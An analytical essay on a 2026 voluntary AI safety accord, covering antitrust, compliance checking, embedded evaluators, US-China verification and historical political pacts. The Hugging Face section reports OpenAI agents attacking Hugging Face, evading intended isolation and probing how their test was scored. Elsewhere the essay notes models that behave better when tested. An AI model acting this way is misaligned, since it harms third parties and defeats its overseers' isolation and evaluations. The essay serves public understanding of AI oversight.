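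The risk under antitrust law depends on what the companies agree to do. American courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement on how to test models would probably get this more lenient treatment. An agreement to release fewer models or delay them looks much more like a limit on output.

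Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that believing competition is dangerous is not a defence under the Sherman Act. AI developers would have to argue that a slowdown improves competition, for instance by making products trustworthy enough to sell, and not just that it makes the world safer. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. The users who sued four developers in September had no help from the government.

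Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing a rival do so. It can also publish the conditions under which it would slow down, as Anthropic has, although if a rival publicly accepted those conditions, a plaintiff could argue that the two had made an agreement. Competitors can generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress limited the pace of development, companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

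On balance, antitrust law is a minor problem for the Accord's auditors but a serious one for an explicit agreement on speed. Even so, an antitrust exemption is not strictly a prior condition for slowing down, since companies could slow down separately, or sign an agreement and defend it in court. But if they slowed down separately, they would have no promises or agreed penalties, and each company would again be relying on its rivals' self-interest. A firm exemption would have to come from Congress, whose threat to legislate also gives the companies a reason to keep their promises.

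## How parties can check that others comply

Rivals can respond to a breach only if they know about it. Suppose two developers promise to test every new model for two weeks before using it to help build the next one. Each does this work on its own computers, so neither can tell whether the other is keeping the promise. That does no harm if both would have waited anyway, for instance because they feared an accident. But a pact matters most for promises that each party keeps only because the others do, and those promises fail if nobody can check them.

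### From a promise to a penalty

Checking takes five steps:

1. The parties state a duty that somebody can measure.
2. A reviewer gets access to the evidence.
3. The reviewer tests whether the company has done its duty.
4. The reviewer reports the result to people who can respond.
5. Those people act on it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked. A breach then leads to a response with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In the example in *When an agreement enforces itself*, a penalty deters racing if its size multiplied by the probability of catching the company is more than 2, so here the penalty would have to be more than about 6. Making one step perfect raises the probability of a response only to 0.41, and if any step never works, the probability is zero.

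The Accord is weak at the first step. Without a common auditor or testing method, six auditors could pass six companies by six different standards. A precise measure may also miss gains in capability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Rivals could compare their figures if they all used the same text. But a base model is a model before its later training, which can make it much more capable without changing the base model's score.

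Giving reviewers access creates risks for the company as well as for the reviewer. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers may therefore have a good reason to limit what reviewers can take away.

Testing can fail even when the company cooperates. Evaluators often used to receive only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access comes too late or is too limited. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave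 better than usual.

Safety reporting can conflict with protecting trade secrets, because the details of how a company trains a model can be both necessary for judging the danger and valuable to competitors. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Full publication may also make reports less candid, since the nuclear industry's inspectors wrote more candidly once only the plant's owner received their reports.

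The Accord leaves it to each company's board to act on the findings. A Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That would give the commission much stronger access than any voluntary reviewer has, but it is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, not breaches of the Accord.

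### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Access | Independence | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything | None | The company | The company, and the public if it chooses to publish |
| An external auditor under the Accord | Whatever the company agrees to | Limited, because the company chooses and hires the auditor | The company | The company's board |
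| An evaluator embedded in the company | Internal systems and some staff, within negotiated limits | Greater if the evaluator takes no payment, but the company still chooses it | It varies | The company, and the public after redactions |
| A government institute | Models before release, if the company agrees | Independent of the company, though its government may want the technology | Taxpayers | The government and the company, which may publish parts |

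Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but the American and British ones, unlike the European Commission, need its permission to test its models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had worked with both institutes and with private testers, including METR and Apollo Research. Outside testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", so it decided which findings to make public.

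The results of an outside review also depend on who chooses its questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. A reviewer that starts from a company's claim may well find that it is false, but is less likely to find a danger the company has made no claim about.

### The Hugging Face investigation

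After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had happened. They and OpenAI published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

Self-reporting depends on a company knowing what its models are doing, and the victim of an attack may learn of it first. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, OpenAI could not have reported its failure, however honest it was.

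METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Producing these figures requires records of what the agents wrote and did, which outside tests of the finished model cannot provide. Most of those records would have been on OpenAI's systems, so the reviewers, though independent in their judgement, relied on the company under review for much of their evidence. It is also much harder for an investigator to show that a set of records is complete than to count the messages in it.

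The agents' motive was harder to establish. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. METR's caution is sensible, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

An inquiry into one attack also cannot show how often similar incidents happen. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August reports could neither confirm nor refute this allegation. Checking it would require access to OpenAI's records on all 80 incidents.

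METR had published a guide to such investigations on 28 July, covering the questions investigators should answer and the access they might need. But these investigations start after the damage is done. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company before anything goes wrong.

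### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei and Altman both promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, NDTV reports. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR's staff can now look for evidence themselves, whereas its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report used internal documents and written answers that the company provided, along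 with interviews with key employees.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of the company's three planned tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. Whether he is right depends on what they are looking for. Suppose one internal record in 20 contains evidence of a breach. A random sample of 60 records will include at least one of them with probability

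1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A small team can catch a widespread bad practice if it may pick any record and recognises the evidence. It would probably miss one secret project, because the probability of finding evidence falls to about 0.06 if only one record in 1,000 contains any.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Apollo is looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

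Transluce has more restrictive terms at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week pilot as "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to come from internal use. However, Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

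In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

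The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that it covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

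Outsiders know about the dispute only because the pilot's terms let Apollo Research explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It may be the most useful clause in the agreement, because readers who know what a reviewer could not see can decide how much to discount a report that found no problems.

The discount can be large. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI is complying with some promise, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm (again, the numbers are invented). If the reviewers would find a breach only one time in four, a clean report raises the rival's estimate to

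0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.76

If the second team of reviewers would find a violation nine times in ten, a clean report from them raises the estimated probability that the rival is complying to about 96 per cent. That is enough to meet the threshold in the earlier example, where five evenly matched developers each needed to be about 84 per cent sure of every other one. A clean report from the first team would leave the estimate below that threshold.

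Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right so far, since one of the four evaluators says its own access falls short of the pledge. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the Accord, but those are much less demanding than the pledge.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same tests to each and publish results that rivals could compare. This could make up for part of what the Accord leaves out, with METR as the nearest thing to a common auditor. However, METR would also be a single point of failure, and either company can still decide not to invite it back.

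### The United States and China

Disputes over access are harder to resolve between American and Chinese developers than among American developers, who share a legal system. The American and Chinese governments have also only begun to discuss AI safety.

After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

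The announcement left the practical details open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in the article, imagined AI agents from one country getting into the other's infrastructure. He thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but could not see how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate.

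A government can use a hotline to say that an attack was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Records from inside the developer would be more convincing, but leaders in a military crisis might have only hours to decide how to respond. It took six weeks to publish an account of the Hugging Face attack, even though the company, the victim and the reviewers were all based in the United States and willing to cooperate.

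Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Compliance with the agreement is hard to check without published wording.

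### What one state could verify about another

A commitment between states is easier to verify if a breach would be large, slow and visible from above. The table sorts some possible commitments by these three features.

| Commitment | What the other state could see | Could it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Build no computing site above a certain size | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from satellites | Fairly well, without anyone's permission |
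| Train no model above a computing limit | Very little from outside | Only with inspectors or trusted monitoring equipment on site |
| Test every model before release | The released model and any published results | Partly, by running its own tests afterwards |
| Do not let AI systems build their successors | Almost nothing | Only with deep access to staff and records |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Almost nothing | No, because a change of software could undo it overnight |

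The first two rows differ a great deal in practice. The limit in the FRONTIER Act, for example, is 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so some 29,000 such chips could reach the limit in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need about 40 megawatts, which is ordinary for a large data centre. Satellite images can reveal a site that draws a gigawatt, but they cannot show which of many 40-megawatt buildings is training a model and which is streaming films. Newer chips would need less space and power for the same run, and a developer could also divide the work among several sites.

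Testing released models is more promising than it looks, though it favours American testers. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American testers can download the models and examine them for as long as they like. Chinese testers usually have to use American models through a service that the developer controls. Neither side can test a model that the other keeps secret.

Evaluators embedded at AI developers could in theory check what other methods miss. But OpenAI restricts what even a friendly American non-profit may see, and no developer seems likely to admit inspectors chosen by a rival power.

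Arms control has also been limited by what each side could check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their launchers for long-range land-based missiles and to cap those on submarines. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites rather than inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor. The agreement covered launchers because they were visible by satellite. It did not limit warheads, and both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the agreed limits.

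Large computing sites are the closest AI equivalent to missile launchers. A cap on them could work without trust or inspectors, which gives some support to the claim that rivals need no enforcement body beforehand. But it would also give each country a strong reason to get more out of every permitted site through better chips and training methods, which satellites cannot detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in the Straits Times article, considers any arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

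The comparison is weaker in other respects. A missile silo has one purpose, but a data centre that trains a frontier model can also store hospital records, so a cap would cost both economies far more than a freeze on silos did. Private companies own most of the computing sites and would have to accept the limit too, whereas the superpowers owned their missiles. Destroying a silo removes a launcher, but a country that closes a data centre keeps every model it trained there, because a copy fits on a few disks.

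## Who is at the table and who is left out

Six companies and a president signed the Accord, but everyone who uses AI, competes with it for work or lives near a data centre has an interest in its terms. According to the fourth premise, an institution that develops from such a bargain will protect these people too. Negotiators have some good reasons to exclude most of them from the talks.

### The case for a small table

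Small groups agree faster. As an invented example, suppose that every party must accept a draft and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The probability that six parties all accept is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. With sixteen parties, the number that signed in Seoul, it falls to about 0.19.

Leaving some groups out also reassures those with the most to lose. A landowner, for example, is more likely to accept elections if the people who want to seize his land don't help write the rules.

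But an agreement also has to last. In the example, the group of sixteen does better overall only if its agreement is nearly three times as likely to last as the smaller group's. This is possible because people who had no say may bear the burden of the deal and then reject it, by voting or by force. They may also be the only people who could have enforced it, as trade unions seem to have been in many successful transitions.

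### Venezuela, 1958

Venezuela's largest party, Acción Democrática (AD), governed from 1945 to 1948, alarmed the army, the Church and business, and lost power in a coup. The dictatorship that followed fell in January 1958, after a general strike. According to Karl's *Petroleum and Political Pacts* (1982), the Communists helped found the underground alliance that called the strike. But leaders of the other parties had already decided, at a meeting in New York in late 1957, to deny the Communists an equal place. AD's Rómulo Betancourt thought the CommunParty's programme was too radical for the allies a new democracy would need.

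AD and two rivals, the Christian Democratic COPEI and the Democratic Republican Union, signed the Pact of Punto Fijo on 31 October 1958. They promised to respect the coming election, resist any coup and share the cabinet whoever won. The translation in Brown University Library's *Pact of Punto Fijo* shows that they also set up a commission to monitor compliance and hear complaints, which the Accord lacks.

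A second document, signed by every presidential candidate, fixed economic policy before the election. It protected private capital and ruled out expropriation. Karl describes the central bargain, between AD and business, as an exchange of "the right to rule for the right to make money". Workers got trade-union rights and promises of housing and social security. The army got better pay and equipment, and an implicit assurance that nobody would hold it accountable for the dictatorship.

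By the time Karl was writing, power had passed three times between opposing parties, which was unique in Latin America. AD had deliberately used less power than it had won, so that its rivals would have a reason to defend the system. The exclusion of the left led to a guerrilla war. AD's youth wing broke away in 1960 and later took up arms, as did the Communists, but the government defeated them. The pact survived partly because the left was weak. Oil had delayed the growth of an industrial working class, so party leaders could safely leave the Communists out.

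Oil revenue also paid for the bargain, through subsidies for business and some of the highest wages on the continent. When prices fell in the 1980s, the parties could no longer satisfy everyone. Deadly riots followed in 1989, and two coups failed in 1992. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had led the first coup, and a new constitution replaced the old one the next year.

Brewer-Carías (2022), in *El “Pacto de Punto Fijo” de 1958 como punto de partida*, defends the pact as the beginning of democracy in Venezuela, which he describes as the Latin American country with the weakest democratic tradition, and objects to the pact's demonisation since 1999. Forty years of elected civilian government followed, which is a long time for a deal among three parties to last. But the parties had shared out the state among themselves, so voters who tired of one had little reason to trust the others.

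### Colombia, 1958 to 1974

In Colombia, the enemies were the two traditional parties, the Liberals and the Conservatives. *The State and the Peasantry in Contemporary Colombia* puts the death toll of the undeclared civil war between 1946 and 1958 at almost 200,000. The two parties then formed the National Front, under which they alternated in the presidency for sixteen years and split congressional seats and government posts equally.

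The Library of Congress credits the arrangement with a gradual decline in confrontation. But every measure needed support from both parties, which led to stalemate in government and apathy among voters.

Venezuela's Communists could at least stand for election in 1958. Colombia reserved public office for Liberals and Conservatives, so followers of the former dictator Gustavo Rojas Pinilla had to run under those labels. In 1970 Rojas lost the presidency to the official candidate by 63,557 votes out of about 4 million. His supporters alleged fraud, and some of them later helped found a guerrilla movement, M-19, named after the date of the election.

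Two other groups were already fighting. Country Studies' *Opposition to the National Front* dates the National Liberation Army to 1964 and the first operations of the FARC, later the country's largest guerrilla force, to 1966. The National Front ended roughly on schedule with an open presidential election in 1974, although coalition governments continued until 1986. The guerrilla war lasted decades longer. The pact largely ended the violence between the parties that signed it, but another conflict grew among people it had excluded.

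### Did the pacts cause these results?

The political scientist Frances Hagopian blames pacts for much of what went wrong in Brazil, where the military gradually gave up power between 1974 and 1985. Encarnación (2003), in *The Legacy of Transitions*, summarises her argument that traditional politicians used their deals with the outgoing regime to keep their patronage networks and electoral laws that favoured powerful regional elites. Even the 1988 constitution failed to restrain the armed forces effectively. Cammett (2016), in *Lessons and Pitfalls of Transitions to Democracy*, similarly concludes that pacts may make transitions smoother but tend to let elites keep their privileges.

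Encarnación disputes this as a general rule. Przeworski warned that pacts could become "cartels of incumbents against contenders", but in Spain the incumbents did not last. Suárez's party fell from 47 per cent of parliamentary seats in 1977 to 3 per cent in 1982. Social spending rose from 9.2 per cent of national income in 1975 to 15.3 per cent in 1991. Encarnación attributes the difference to who took part. The Moncloa negotiators ranged from Communists to conservatives, and the left-wing parties had close ties to the unions, so union members were in effect represented even though the unions did not sign.

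Other causes are hard to rule out. Brazil's regional elites were powerful before they negotiated a pact, and might have kept their privileges without one. The FARC grew out of armed communist groups older than the National Front. In Venezuela, Karl considers oil a necessary condition for democracy, and falling oil revenue would have strained any government. Encarnación's case has the same weakness, since Spain was also growing richer and preparing to join the European Community.

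His explanation is still useful because it does not require everyone to take part in the negotiations. Spanish workers' representatives would have lost votes by betraying them. The Accord's negotiators answer mainly to shareholders, except for the administration's officials, who answer to a president.

### Who attended the White House meeting without signing

Hindustan Times names five executives who came to the meeting on 29 September but did not sign:

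- Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft
- Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon
- Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD
- Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software

Microsoft and Amazon are the important absentees. Both train their own models and rent computing power to other developers, and neither has to hire an auditor under the December deadlines. They don't seem to object to safety commitments in general, since both signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

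According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, the Accord was Mark Zuckerberg's idea. It came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, when the two sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

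All this took about a week, as the argument for negotiating in small groups would predict. The EU code took about ten months, with nearly 1,000 participants. But it is also far more detailed and had a statute behind it, so the number of participants doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Microsoft or Amazon could still join, though they would be joining an agreement drafted by a competitor.

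### Chinese developers and downloadable models

No Chinese developer signed the Accord, and the United States has partly built its diplomacy around excluding China. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. It also reports, citing Reuters, that the planned US-China channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet working.

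The declaration covers supply chains, not safe AI development, so it doesn't prevent a separate safety agreement with China. Still, a group that forms partly to protect itself from a rival will find it awkward to let that rival join later.

How much it matters who is left out depends on the danger. An agreement among the leading developers covers most of the risk of an accident with the world's most advanced system, for as long as those developers stay ahead. But one capable model outside the agreement may be enough to help somebody make a pathogen.

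Freely downloadable models make the second problem worse. Suppose they trail the signatories by eight months (another invented number), and the signatories develop a dangerous capability but refuse to release it. About eight months later, anyone can download a model that has it, and users can often remove the developer's safeguards. If the signatories also slow development by three months while outsiders carry on, their lead shrinks to five months. An agreement without the outsiders can therefore give people time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but it cannot keep the capability from the public indefinitely.

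### What civil society has been able to do

The Accord is a fairly clear case of exclusion. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* names only technology executives, Johnson and cabinet officials as guests. Neither that article nor the accounts of the drafting mention an advocacy group, a trade union or an independent researcher. A consumer group would probably have asked for the auditors' findings to be public.

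Civil society had a formal place in drafting the EU code, although the drafters also held separate workshops for developers. The European Commission ran the drafting under a law, so advocacy groups did not need an invitation from the companies.

Elsewhere, civil society groups have had more success after agreements were negotiated than during the negotiations. The PauseAI campaign helped get Google to say more about its outside testers. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce now examine models from inside the developers, which gives them better information than most regulators have. But they are there with the companies' permission, so although they can report a problem, they cannot demand a concession in return for their approval.

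People left out of the Accord can still benefit from it where their interests match the signatories'. A company loses money and reputation if its model attacks a hospital, so it has its own reasons to prevent that. The four layers of control do not cover lost jobs, privacy or the electricity that data centres use, where a company may gain from what harms others. So the fourth premise holds for some dangers, probably including the worst ones, but fails for many everyday harms.

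### Could AI employees play the part of a trade union?

In July 2026, senior employees of several frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked governments to support a joint slowdown. Two months later Amodei gave his essay nearly the same title, and Altman repeated the phrase. The letter may have helped make a slowdown respectable among executives, though the summer's incidents would have pushed them the same way.

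Unions helped successful pacts by imposing costs, and a letter to governments does not do that to an employer. Let *W* be what a walkout would cost the company, *S* the cost of the slowdown that employees want, and *r* the probability, in management's eyes, that they would really walk out. The company has a reason to give way if

*rW* > *S*

If a company would lose 10 from a slowdown and 20 from a walkout, management has reason to slow down only if it thinks a walkout is more than 50 per cent likely. A letter can raise this perceived likelihood, *r*, a little by showing employees how many colleagues agree with them. But many employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes their threat to walk out less believable. The loss from a walkout, *W*, may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Once *W* drops to 10, management would gain nothing by slowing down,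 even if a walkout were certain.

Employees of AI companies have shown that they can put pressure on their employers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. Threatening to join a rival would not work as a way to win a slowdown, because researchers who moved would speed up the rival's work. Employees of several companies would have to stop work together, and they have no organisation that could call a strike or end it once a deal was made.

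In 2018 Google's staff changed what their company built. Thousands signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue. Google also pledged after the protest not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped that pledge in 2025. An established union might still have been there to defend it.

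Employees sometimes organise for goals other than restraint. By mid-November 2026 Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, and staff were petitioning for his return. Musk said he was signing too, according to a headline in Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. Like the OpenAI revolt, the petition aimed to bring back a boss. AI employees could become the counterweight that the Accord lacks, but so far they are more like an influential professional group than a union.

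### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Przeworski warned about cartels, and critics such as The American Conservative raise a similar concern about AI, saying that large developers want safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit takes 10 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.01 per cent at one with sales of $50 billion.

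The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers whose training runs exceed its computing limit. Reaching that limit takes about 70 million chip-hours, by the calculation in *How parties can check that others comply*. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone costs about $140 million, so a company that can pay for it can probably pay for a $5 million audit. But as chips become cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed limit and lose the exemption, while better training methods may produce dangerous models below it.

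The charge is weak against the Accord itself, which imposes no duties on non-signatories. It would be stronger if Congress later turned the six signatories' standards into law, because the signatories could choose tests that suit their own products. Even then, the rules might be worth having, since a rule that benefits incumbents can also prevent disasters. Critics would need to show that a fairer rule could prevent them too.

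The voluntary review scheme agreed in August already gives an advantage to the large developers that helped shape it, because smaller developers have not seen its private rulebook and so cannot prepare for a review. Officials could remove most of that advantage by publishing the procedures and deadlines, while keeping secret the test details that would help an attacker.

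## How a pact becomes a lasting institution

The third premise is that an agreement will grow into an institution. For an AI safety agreement to last, its rules must:

- survive a change of leaders, in the companies as well as in government;
- bind newcomers that never signed;
- allow revision without collapsing.

Safety standards need to be revised because those that suit the models of 2026 may miss the dangers of 2028. But making rules easy to revise also makes it easy for the next government to weaken them.

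People may keep following the rules out of habit, as in Rustow's account of Sweden. Habit needs no funding, but it took about a generation to form there, and it does little to restrain a newcomer that never acquired it. A standing body with its own staff and money can keep checking compliance and updating the rules after the founders have left, though whoever funds it can close it or change its mission. Rules written into law bind newcomers automatically and last until somebody gathers the votes to repeal them, but the need for votes also makes them slow to revise.

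### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what is called recombinant DNA. One planned experiment would have put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines. NIH created the committee that October.

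About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments would stay off limits. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

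The Asilomar statement was not binding, but NIH's committee on recombinant DNA met the day after the conference, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. From then on, a university that broke them could lose its NIH grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval, NIH withdrew some of his funding.

These rules are still in force, in amended form, half a century later. They covered every institution that took NIH money for this research, including those that had sent nobody to the California meeting. NIH relaxed them greatly from 1978 onwards, as the feared accidents did not happen. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so the guidelines have lasted without being written into law.

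The scientists contributed expertise and a willingness to wait, but they did not have to create a body to enforce the rules. NIH already had staff who could write and revise rules, and it controlled money that most university biologists needed. Because its power came from that funding, it could only ask private companies without grants to comply.

The analogy to AI is not encouraging, because frontier developers are in the position of those private companies. The federal government could make safety rules a condition of its contracts, but a developer with billions in commercial revenue could give up a contract far more easily than a biologist in 1976 could give up a grant.

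### Poland, 1989

The Polish Round Table ran from February to April 1989. The negotiators legalised Solidarity, created a freely elected Senate and designed a strong presidency for the Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski. They also reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the main chamber for the Communists and their allies, but for one parliament only, after which elections would be fully free.

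In June Solidarity won all 161 seats it could contest in the main chamber and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. It then kept its side of the deal, though it might have gained by breaking it. Voters had rejected nearly all the prominent regime candidates on a special national list, and Solidarity accepted a rule change that let the regime fill the list's empty seats. In July a few Solidarity members of parliament spoiled their ballots or stayed away, and Jaruzelski became president by a single vote.

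In August the Communists' allied parties changed sides, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister. Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, replaced Jaruzelski in December 1990, and Poland held its first fully free parliamentary election in October 1991, well ahead of schedule.

The Round Table's formula for sharing power failed within months. But the agreement had created a parliament that both sides recognised, and that parliament dismantled the old system through its own legal procedures. The Communists lost power but kept their liberty and their right to compete, and their successor party won the 1993 election. A temporary pact can therefore succeed by being replaced, if the parties accept the procedures for replacing it and the replacement still protects what the losers care about most. Poland was also lucky that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to intervene.

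The Accord could succeed in the same way if Congress replaced it with a stronger law. But the Polish pact included an election, which gave the winners authority to go further, and the Accord has no equivalent. Its auditors' findings might persuade Congress to act, but only the companies' boards receive them.

The Asilomar and Polish cases support only a weak version of the third premise. Each bargain lasted because an existing institution took it over, NIH in the Asilomar case and parliament in the Polish one.

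### From promises to state laws

American states have written into law some of what AI companies promised voluntarily. The table compares five laws with the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments.

| Law | Carried over from the promises | Added | Dropped or left out | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publishing a safety framework and reports on new models | A legal duty to follow the framework; incident reports to the state; protection for whistleblowers | Compulsory outside audits | 1 January 2026 |
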